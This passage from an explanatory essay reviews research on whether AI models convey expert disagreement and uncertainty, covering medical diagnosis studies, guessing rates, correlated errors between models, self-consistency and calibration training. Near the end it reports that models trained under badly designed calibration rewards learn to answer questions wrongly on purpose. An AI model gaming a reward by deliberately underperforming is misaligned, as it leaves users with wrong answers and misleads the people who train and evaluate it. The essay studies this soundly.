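One detail of the new experiment counts against the second premise. In 132 of the 750 answers, the model offered several metaphors instead of one, and most of these answers came from five of the 15 models. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the request reliably increased the variety. The models could still produce the less common ideas, and some users saw them without asking.

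### What chatbots leave out of their answers

Medicine offers a more direct test, because doctors often have to keep several diagnoses in mind. They call the list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms a *differential diagnosis*. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. At each stage, the model received more information and had to list the possible diagnoses, choose tests, name the final diagnosis or plan treatment.

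Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, reports that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. On questions about the differential diagnosis, they often failed more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues conclude that doctors preserve uncertainty, whereas models "collapse prematurely onto single answers".

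The scoring makes this gap look much larger than it is. A model failed a question unless it included every correct option and excluded every wrong one, which is much harder when several diagnoses are correct. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 20% of the time. When the researchers analysed accuracy question by question, it was still about 21 percentage points higher for final diagnosis than for differential diagnosis.

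The study also didn't test doctors, so it can't show that they would have kept a better list. The researchers ran the models without their optional reasoning settings or web search, and newer models have replaced those they tested. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, notes that newer models have become better at producing differential diagnoses.

An earlier study in the journal *BMJ Open* looked at how chatbots answer health questions from the public. In February 2025, researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI. According to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*, the researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misleading advice, and rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how chatbots handle ordinary questions,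 or of how current models perform.

The chatbots declined to answer only twice. Both refusals came from Meta AI and, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, concerned anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. A low refusal rate isn't a fault in itself, since a patient usually learns more from an answer that explains a dispute than from a refusal. The tone of the answers is more worrying. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that they were consistently confident, with few caveats, although they were best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, athletic performance and stem cells. A reader could not have told from the tone which subjects the chatbots handled badly.

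Caveats can also go missing when nobody disagrees. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, and that none repeated the central misinformation on some of the more sensitive topics. But on questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models gave a single answer as if it applied everywhere. Experts would agree on the rules in each nation, but the chatbots had merged several correct answers into one that is wrong for some readers.

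### How often current models guess

Newer models differ widely in how readily they admit that they don't know something. Artificial Analysis tests this with 3,000 factual questions. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", but it is easier to think of it as a guessing rate.

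In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 11% of the time. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

The difference matters a great deal to a user. Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. If the first has a guessing rate of 59%, it would give about 24 wrong answers to the other 40, so more than a quarter of its definite answers would be wrong. If the second has a rate of 4%, it would give about two. Its "I don't know" would be a useful sign of uncertainty, because it would appear on nearly all the questions the model could not answer and on none that it could.

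However, a low guessing rate does not guarantee reliable answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of only 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, but the model answered just 16% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22% of all the questions, which is more than it got right.

These figures weaken any claim that training must produce overconfident models. Guessing has also become less common in some models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But all the questions in the test have known answers, and a model that admits when it doesn't know a date may still present one side of a medical dispute as settled.

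### Whether hedges separate settled questions from unsettled ones

Chatbots can describe controversies, and they often add that a patient should see a doctor or that the evidence is mixed. The second premise does not hold for such answers, at least on the surface. But a hedge helps readers identify doubtful questions only if it appears more often in answers to those questions than in answers to others.

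Suppose experts disagree on a quarter of the questions that people ask. If a chatbot hedges on 90% of disputed questions and 90% of settled ones, a reader who sees a hedge should still put the chance of a dispute at 25%. This chatbot hedges on nearly everything, much as the psychiatrist gave nearly every reply a 2 for boundaries. If a second chatbot hedges on 80% of disputed questions and 20% of settled ones, a hedge raises the chance of a dispute to 57%, and an answer without one lowers it to 8%, so readers learn much more from the second chatbot's hedging even though it hedges much less often.

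Researchers could measure this directly by collecting questions on which they already know how experts divide, then counting the hedges in answers to the settled and unsettled ones. The *BMJ Open* study offers less direct evidence, but it suggests that the five chatbots gave few warnings even on their worst subjects. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, describes a similar problem in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026). When he and his colleagues tested models on patients unlike any in the training data, the models gave their recommendations the same confidence scores as they gave those for textbook cases.

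Lange and his colleagues have also shown that this behaviour can change. They designed a framework, BODHI, to make models ask for missing information and express doubt. With it, the share of cases in which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question rose from less than 8% to 97%, and another model's share rose from zero to about 74%. They have tested it only on written cases. A model that asked for more information in every case would also be no better at telling doubtful cases from clear ones. Still, asking is useful when the doubt comes from missing information.

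Even when a chatbot hedges where experts disagree, its answer may leave out most of what a panel of them would reveal. A patient who reads "Surgery is usually the better choice, though some specialists prefer radiotherapy" learns that specialists disagree, but not how many prefer each treatment. The sentence would be true whether 40 out of 100 specialists preferred radiotherapy or only two did, and a patient might reasonably seek another opinion in the first case but not the second.

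## Whether several AI models can stand in for several experts

To check a chatbot's diagnosis, a patient can ask a second chatbot the same question. This is much easier than seeing a second pathologist, and if the two diagnoses conflict, the patient learns that at least one is wrong. How much the patient learns when they match depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

### Products that compare models

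Two companies offer this comparison under the same name, Model Council. Microsoft's version is part of Researcher, a tool in its Copilot assistant that writes long reports. According to Microsoft's support page, Researcher sends the question to a GPT model from OpenAI and a Claude model from Anthropic at the same time. The user receives both full reports and a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each one adds. Microsoft says users can then choose between the reports or combine them "with higher confidence".

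Perplexity's version queries three models, which at launch were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0, according to *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*. Another model then combines the replies into one answer that shows where they agree and where they differ.

Both products show users some of the disagreement that a single answer would leave out. But users depend on the summary to include the differences that matter. Suppose one model recommends surgery first and drugs afterwards, and another recommends the reverse. A summary could truthfully report that both recommend surgery and drugs, although breast cancer specialists often disagree about which should come first. In Microsoft's version, a careful reader can check the summary against the full reports.

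Another Researcher feature, Critique, hides disagreement again. Axios' *One AI isn't enough anymore* (2026) explains that Claude reviews the OpenAI model's answer before the user sees it. If the review removes a doubtful recommendation, the user never learns that the models differed over it. Microsoft reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7 points, or about 14%, above the best published rival on a test of 100 research tasks. The rival was a different company's product, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adding a second model.

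### What a match between two answers is worth

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often both are wrong together. If the models have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation r, the share of questions that both get wrong is:

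p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared causes of error. The table compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.4, close to the average that Kohli measured among nine models.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 64% | 70.4% |
| Models disagree | 32% | 19.2% |
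| Both models wrong | 4% | 10.4% |
| Chance that a shared answer is wrong | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Share of one model's errors that the other exposes | 80% | 48% |

When these two models disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right, however correlated their errors are. Disagreement is therefore just as strong a warning when errors are correlated, but it happens less often. At a correlation of 0.4, the second model disagrees with fewer than half of the first model's wrong answers, and an answer they share is twice as likely to be wrong as it would be if their errors were independent.

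On questions with more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which would give the user some warning. It therefore also matters how often models choose the same wrong answer.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In the first, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In the second, 349 models answered about 12,000 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

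Random choice is a low standard, because exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting. Students who don't know an answer probably also tend to choose the same wrong one. Kim and colleagues did not give the questions to people, so their result doesn't show that models share more mistakes than people do.

Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or used the same architecture, but accurate models from different companies also shared more. The researchers' statistical analysis of the first collection predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. The prediction rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

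Brand names can also make models seem more independent than they are. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A user who consulted both would have learned almost nothing from the second.

The researchers point to studies suggesting that different models come to represent information internally in similar ways, which could explain their shared mistakes. Accurate models might also match more often for simpler reasons. A weak model makes many scattered errors on easy questions, while the few errors a strong model makes probably fall on questions with an unusually tempting wrong answer. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

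### How nine models divided on 1,000 questions

Kohli found that nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and also recorded how often the majority was right at each level of agreement. The models came from seven families, each a group of related models from one developer. They judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

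The table covers the 889 pairs on which the models used at most two of the three labels. The last column gives Kohli's estimate of how often the majority would have been right if the models' errors had been independent, after allowing for some pairs being harder than others.

| Models' vote | Number of pairs | Majority right | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 319 | 90.9% | nearly 100% |
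| 8 to 1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7 to 2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Disagreement among the models was a useful sign of uncertainty. The majority was right on 90.9% of the unanimous pairs, but on only 63.1% of the 681 pairs on which the models disagreed. Someone who saw the votes could have picked out the answers that most needed checking.

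Unanimity among the models was much weaker evidence than it looked. All nine agreed on the label for 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, the share would have been about 0.02%. On another 22 pairs, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong labels.

Choosing models from different companies helped very little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. One pair was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose errors correlated at 0.59, so the two counted as about 1.3 independent judges. Microsoft's Model Council combines newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody seems to have published how strongly their errors correlate. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering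 made their errors more alike, and the effective number of independent judges fell from 2.18 to 1.94.

### Whether people are more independent than models

Kohli also estimated an effective number for people, which was between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of sentence tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The method can't establish that people make much more varied mistakes than the models, although the difference seems to suggest it.

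The data recorded only how many people chose each label, not who chose it. Kohli therefore drew ten labels at random for each pair of sentences and treated them as ten people's answers. This assumes that it makes no difference who gave which label. The result is a reasonable average for strangers picked from a large crowd, but it can't show whether particular people tend to make the same errors. Two pathologists who trained in the same laboratory, for example, might share far more errors than two strangers do.

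A more serious problem is that Kohli scored the people against their own majority, which limits how correlated their errors can appear to be. Their most common label was correct by definition, so there could be no pair of sentences on which nearly all of them were wrong, while there were 51 pairs on which nearly all the models were wrong.

An invented example shows how much difference the scoring can make. Suppose a crowd answers yes-or-no questions, and the share of people who disagree with the majority varies evenly between 0 and 50% from one question to the next. That share has an average of 0.25 and a variance of about 0.021. Dividing the variance by 0.25 × 0.75 gives an error correlation of 0.11 between two people drawn at random. Ten people would then have an effective number of five, in the middle of Kohli's range for people, even if the majority was often wrong.

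A fairer comparison would follow the same individuals across many questions whose answers we know from another source. For our purposes, those individuals should also be experts, whereas the people who labelled the sentences were crowd workers. Kohli's data do show that the models often failed to reproduce the crowd's divisions. Pairs that split the models were only somewhat more likely to split the people, with a rank correlation of 0.30.

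### Disagreement as a warning of error

When a model is confidently wrong, its uncertainty can't be used to detect the error. Asking it again won't help if it gives the same wrong answer every time. A second model may help, because it doesn't always make the same mistake.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, collected either ten answers from one model or two from each of five models, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Across ten tasks, using five models gave a better indication of which answers were wrong. Other models were especially useful when one model's answers hardly varied. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the wrong ones differed more from other models' answers than the right ones did. The method worked best on tasks with a single correct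 answer, such as factual questions.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found a cheaper method, in which the second model doesn't have to write an answer. It reads the first model's answer, and the software calculates how probable the second model considers each word. In their illustration, one model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The other gives "1942" a low probability, which suggests an error. (The correct year is 1941.)

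The researchers tested the method by picking one wrong answer and one right answer at random and measuring how often the wrong one had the higher warning score. A useless score would be higher for the wrong answer 50% of the time. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the figure was 73% on average for the second model's surprise and 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. But when one model checked another's answers to trivia questions, the first model's surprise at its own answers did better, at 89% compared with 77% for the second model's surprise.

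Both studies relied mainly on small models, with at most nine billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). They show that disagreement between models can reveal errors that a single model makes with confidence, but this advantage could be smaller for leading models, especially if more accurate models share more of their errors.

### Finding the errors that agreement hides

Comparing two models' answers can't reveal an error that both make in the same way. Gorbett and colleagues looked for other ways to find such errors. They gave 15 models true and false claims and examined the models in pairs. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, even after correcting for some models' tendency to answer yes.

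They could detect some of these errors without knowing the right answers, by testing each claim together with its opposite. One of their examples pairs the claim that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two with the claim that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both share an error. A user could try something similar by asking a chatbot whether one drug is safer than another, then asking in a new conversation whether it is more dangerous. But this only detects errors when a model contradicts itself. If both models consistently answer that sixty-one is larger, the test can't distinguish their answers from correct ones.

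The researchers also trained detectors to find shared errors using the models' internal activity. When comparing a random false claim with a random true one, the best detector scored 82% on the kinds of claims it had learned from, but detectors scored only 64 to 66% on new collections of claims. Ordinary users of commercial chatbots also can't see this internal activity.

Pairing models from different families again made little difference. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, errors were less correlated in mixed pairs (0.26 instead of 0.36). Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the verdicts another way.

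The formula for joint errors shows why. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of questions both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting both error rates to 15% lowers the share to 6.8%. Someone choosing a second model should therefore consider how accurate it is as well as who made it.

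### Whether combining models gives better answers

Some people consult several models to get a better answer rather than to learn how doubtful the answer is. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested this with 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

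Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the 15 models were right 74.6% of the time on average, and the majority did better than 11 of them, so a lawyer who did not know which model to trust would have done well to follow the vote. The vote gave a model that was right 58% of the time as much weight as Gemini, so shared errors account for only part of the gap.

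Some of the hardest questions depended on information none of the models had. One concerned a government resolution that the researchers had not supplied, and all 15 models got it wrong. Consulting more models can't solve this problem, just as nine pathologists can't see a tumour that the biopsy needle missed.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. No vote among the models could have produced a right answer to those problems, because no model had given one. Based on the average correlation between pairs of models, Chen expected all of them to fail on only about 2% of the problems.

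Multiple-choice tests can hide this kind of failure. In a set of difficult science questions with four options each, Chen found no question that all the models missed. But if 52 models guessed at random, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is less than one in a million. When Chen asked 79 of the questions again without the options, there were 10 (12.7%) that every model got wrong. Patients and lawyers rarely supply a list of possible answers, so the 98.4% for Colombian law probably overstates how often at least one model would answer correctly in practice. But AI models graded the open answers, so a few of the ten failures could be grading errors.

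Combining models works better when they are about equally good. Chen tried all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and found that a majority vote usually did worse than the group's best member. On the harder test, the vote was right 10 percentage points less often on average, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. But among models of similar accuracy, a mixed group of three beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points.

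Douven obtained a larger gain by learning from past questions how to weight each model. He asked 15 models for the probability of events that people had bet on in Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The main test used 94 questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended. The score was the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

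The simple average of the 15 models scored 0.313, which is worse than always saying 50%. Two methods that weighted the models scored 0.241 and 0.264. Both did better than any single model, but only the first beat always saying 50%, and not by much. The first method tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others', and its weights depended little on which models were most accurate. The gain therefore came from differences in how the models erred, but finding those differences required a record of past outcomes, which a user who asks several chatbots one question doesn't have.

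On a larger set of 208 questions, traders on Manifold did far better than the models. The market's probabilities on the date the newest models' training data ended scored 0.132, while the models' average scored 0.266 (lower is better). The traders could follow the news and respond to one another's bets, while the models worked alone and could not search the web. Douven notes that in a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues, 12 models did about as well as 925 volunteer forecasters, who also worked separately. The traders' advantage may therefore reflect the value of exchanging information more than any special independence of human judgment.

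### Teams of models in medicine

There is some evidence that mixed teams of models give safer medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases based on real requests from generalist physicians to specialists. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated how much good or harm each of 4,249 possible actions would do. Following a single AI system's advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an important test.

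The researchers then combined three leading models in different ways. A model could review its own answer, revise another model's answer or merge several answers into one. Teams with models from different companies did better than models from one company that reviewed their own work. Wu and colleagues conclude that teams can reduce harm, but they compared teams using an overall score that gives more weight to severe errors, so we can't tell from it how many harmful answers the mixed teams avoided. Not every team helped. The gains depended on a strong model as the final reviewer, and the researchers warn that a carelessly assembled team can do worse than a single model.

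*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) also reports a benefit from deliberation. The study compared three councils of four models each with 12 single models on 100 written eye cases.

It makes sense that reviewing would work better here than voting did on the exams. If one model omits a blood test and another includes it, the reviewer can add the test to the plan even if most of the models left it out. But the physician still receives one plan. If two models recommended starting a drug and the third rated it dangerous, the finished plan may not mention the disagreement, so the physician can get better advice without learning how doubtful it is.

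### What a patient can infer

Suppose a patient asks two models whether a slide shows cancer. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors correlate at 0.4. If the models disagree, the patient has no reason to prefer either answer and a good reason to ask a pathologist for another reading. If both say cancer, the probability that they are right is about 87%, compared with 94% when two equally accurate pathologists whose errors are independent both say cancer.

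Agreement between two models may be weaker evidence if they have only the first pathologist's written report. It is a check on how to interpret the report, but both models will probably repeat any mistake in it. A second pathologist can look at the tissue and notice something the report left out.

Agreement between models is also poor evidence that experts agree. In the earlier example, post-training left the model recommending surgery 96% of the time, although only 60 of 100 specialists preferred it. If another company trained a second model on similar text in a similar way, both would nearly always recommend surgery. A patient who asked both would usually see them agree, even though 40 of the 100 specialists would not choose surgery.

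## Getting a model to say how likely it is to be right

A patient who can't find out how nine pathologists would divide can still ask the chatbot how likely its diagnosis is to be right. If the reply is "cancer, 70%", and diagnoses given a 70% probability are right seven times in ten, the patient gets some of the warning that a six-to-three split would have given. That would greatly weaken the argument's third premise, that nothing else in the answer supplies the same information.

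### Where the number comes from

The easiest way to get a probability from a model is to add an instruction such as "state how likely your answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100". The model then writes a number as it would write any other text. This works with every chatbot and takes almost no extra effort, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the number matches how often the model is right.

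Researchers can also read the probabilities that the model computes for each word, if the developer makes them available. These probabilities reflect uncertainty about both the facts and the wording. A model may put nearly all its probability on cancer but split it between "cancer", "carcinoma" and "a malignant tumour". Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced a method called P(True) to get around this problem. Researchers show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true".

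When a model reasons before answering, it has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes the final one, so the words of that answer are almost certain to follow. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the probability of those words was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

Another method is to ask the same question several times in separate conversations. The answers can differ because the software selects words partly at random. *Self-consistency* is the share of answers that match the most common one. For example, a patient could paste the description from a breast biopsy report into ten separate chatbot conversations, ask for the diagnosis in each, and count how many answers match the most common one.

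| Answer | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "DCIS" | 3 | DCIS |
| "Ductal carcinoma in situ" | 2 | DCIS |
| "Cancer that hasn't left the milk ducts" | 1 | DCIS |
| "Atypia" | 2 | Atypia |
| "Atypical ductal hyperplasia" | 1 | Atypia |
| "Invasive cancer" | 1 | Invasive cancer |

Six of the ten answers mean DCIS, so self-consistency is 60%. A program that compared only the wording would put it at 30%. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this problem by measuring how much the answers vary in meaning:

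1. Collect ten answers to the same question.
2. Have a language model check whether each answer implies the other, given the question, and group those that do.
3. Multiply each group's share of the answers by the natural logarithm of that share, add up the results and change the sign.

For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this *semantic entropy* is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten meant different things. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.70 and make the model look much less certain than it was.

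Semantic entropy also depends on how the other answers are divided, which self-consistency ignores. Self-consistency would still be 60% whether the other four answers had all been atypia or had named four different diseases, but the entropy would be 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in the second.

### How to score a confidence signal

*Calibration error* measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then answers another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 20 points and zero. Calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level, so here it is 10 points.

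The *ranking score* is how often a randomly chosen wrong answer looks less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Gorbett and Jana used it for disagreement between models. The chatbot in the example scores only about 55%, when a useless signal would score 50%, because it gave 30 of its 70 wrong answers with 90% confidence.

A chatbot can do well on one of these scores and poorly on the other. If it put 70% on every answer and was right 70% of the time, it would have no calibration error, but its ranking score would be 50%. A patient could learn from the 70% how often the chatbot is right overall, but not which answers to check.

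The *Brier score*, the squared-error score that Douven used for forecasts, reflects both qualities as well as accuracy, and a lower score is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 15 models on 200 four-option questions. Some questions were almost impossible to answer, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875.

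Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their true chance of being right. But Gemini was right on 82.7% of the questions and the volunteer on only 70.5%. If each had given every answer the same confidence, matching their overall accuracy, they would have scored 0.143 and 0.208. Varying their confidence improved Gemini's score by about a quarter and the volunteer's by about half, so this one person was better than Gemini at telling which answers to doubt.

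### When a model agrees with itself and is wrong

Semantic entropy did better than the simpler methods in its first large test. Farquhar and colleagues report that its ranking score averaged 79% across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with about 70% for P(True) and 69% for entropy without grouping by meaning. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) compared methods on ten open models and 1,810 clinical exam questions. Semantic entropy also did best there, although its reliability varied between medical specialties.

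Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined self-consistency more closely, using 265,000 answers. Fifty-three people from a graduate computing course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models graduate-level science questions with four options and questions from a mathematics competition, repeating each question 50 times. Agreement among the answers only weakly predicted whether the most common one was right, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

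GPT-4.1, the largest of the models, was the most consistent. On 77% of the science cases, at least 40 of its 50 answers agreed, but that shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In the remaining cases, its most common answer was wrong about 65% of the time. The error rate across all the science cases was 52%, only four points higher than when its answers mostly agreed.

A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, gave a more useful signal when it reasoned step by step. It reached the same level of agreement on 59% of the science cases. It was wrong on 28% of those and about 62% of the rest.

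Some of the agreement had little to do with science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the mini model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that its choices depended partly on the options' positions in the list. Some answer keys may also have been wrong. The course data did not include the exact model versions, but in a small repeat with known versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the mini model but no more accurate.

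Ding also tested three Claude models newer than the GPT-4.1 models, which date from 2025, drawing ten answers to each of 48 science questions. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent. It gave at least eight matching answers on 88% of the questions, but was wrong on 36% of those. When Sonnet 4.6 gave at least eight matching answers, it was wrong 20% of the time. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, but they also suggest that the most consistent model is not necessarily the one whose consistency best indicates a correct answer.

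Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which may make repeated sampling less revealing. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else. On graduate science questions, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. The rate rose in all ten such comparisons. Errors made with reasoning on tend to be on harder problems, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose in all nine comparisons that could be limited to problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes.

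However, reasoning also reduced the share of problems that the models usually got wrong, from 37% to 14% on average. A user of a reasoning model therefore sees fewer errors, but is less likely to catch the remaining ones by asking again.

The most recent evidence comes from *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026), which asked models about documents that give familiar words a special meaning, without showing the definition. In one contract, "Trademarks" meant only the names on an attached list. On invented documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong, and on 93 of those it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. For common words with a new meaning, disagreement among the samples had a ranking score of 56%, and stated confidence scored 46%, slightly worse than chance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 37% of the questions about such words wrong.

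DeepSeek had no sign that anything was missing. When Wu and Xiao supplied the definitions, its accuracy rose from 70% to 97%. Asking it to first explain the words from its own knowledge raised accuracy only to 71%.

These methods are known to miss errors that a model repeats each time it answers. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that if a model "makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that". More worryingly, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Consistent to Detect* that larger models made fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many repeated ones. P(True), which doesn't depend on the answers differing, also did worse at detecting repeated errors.

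### Repeated sampling in medicine

In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, a preregistered study, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on medical questions. They drew ten answers to each question. Taking a majority vote raised accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points, but the disagreement among the answers, which a vote discards, helped identify wrong ones.

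How much it helped depended on the task. On questions about long patient records, the ranking score was 73%, and dropping the half of the answers with the most disagreement raised accuracy on the rest by 10.2 points. On decisions about whether to admit emergency patients, the ranking score was 56% and the gain was 4.3 points.

The difference came from how the models erred. On the patient records, average self-agreement was 94% for right answers and 77% for wrong ones. On the emergency cases, it was 83% and 79%, so self-agreement barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Eryılmaz and colleagues conclude that sampling can pick out arbitrary errors for a doctor to check but misses confident, repeatable errors, which concern clinicians most. A patient who asks ten times and gets varied answers has good reason to seek help, but learns much less from getting the same answer every time.

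### Training a model to state its uncertainty

Ordinary training rewards a right answer equally whether the model states 51% or 100% confidence. Damani and colleagues added a penalty based on the Brier score to the reward. The model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and that 1 or 0.

Suppose the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 100% confidence, it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 points. If it states 70%, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, so it averages 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 points. No other stated confidence gives a higher average.

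Developers have to balance the two parts carefully. If they rewarded only calibration, the model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, whereas the honest 70% would lose 0.21 on average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that models do learn to answer some questions wrongly on purpose under badly designed rewards. Doubling the penalty in Damani's scheme is enough to create this incentive. A model whose best answer had a 30% chance of being right would average 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12 points for honesty, and 0 for a deliberate mistake.

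With the balanced reward, Damani and colleagues reduced calibration error from 37 points under ordinary training to 3 points on the kind of question used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On new kinds of question, calibration error fell from 46 to 21 points, and the ranking score rose from 50% to 68%. The model therefore learned something general about its own mistakes, but its percentages were still far off on the new questions.

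In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state in one reply the uncertainty that repeated sampling would have revealed. Its calibration error fell from 42 to 7 points on familiar questions and to 3 on a new set of mathematics problems, but its ranking score on the new problems was only 67%. Since the training targets came from repeated sampling, the model probably also inherited that method's tendency to miss errors that recur across samples.

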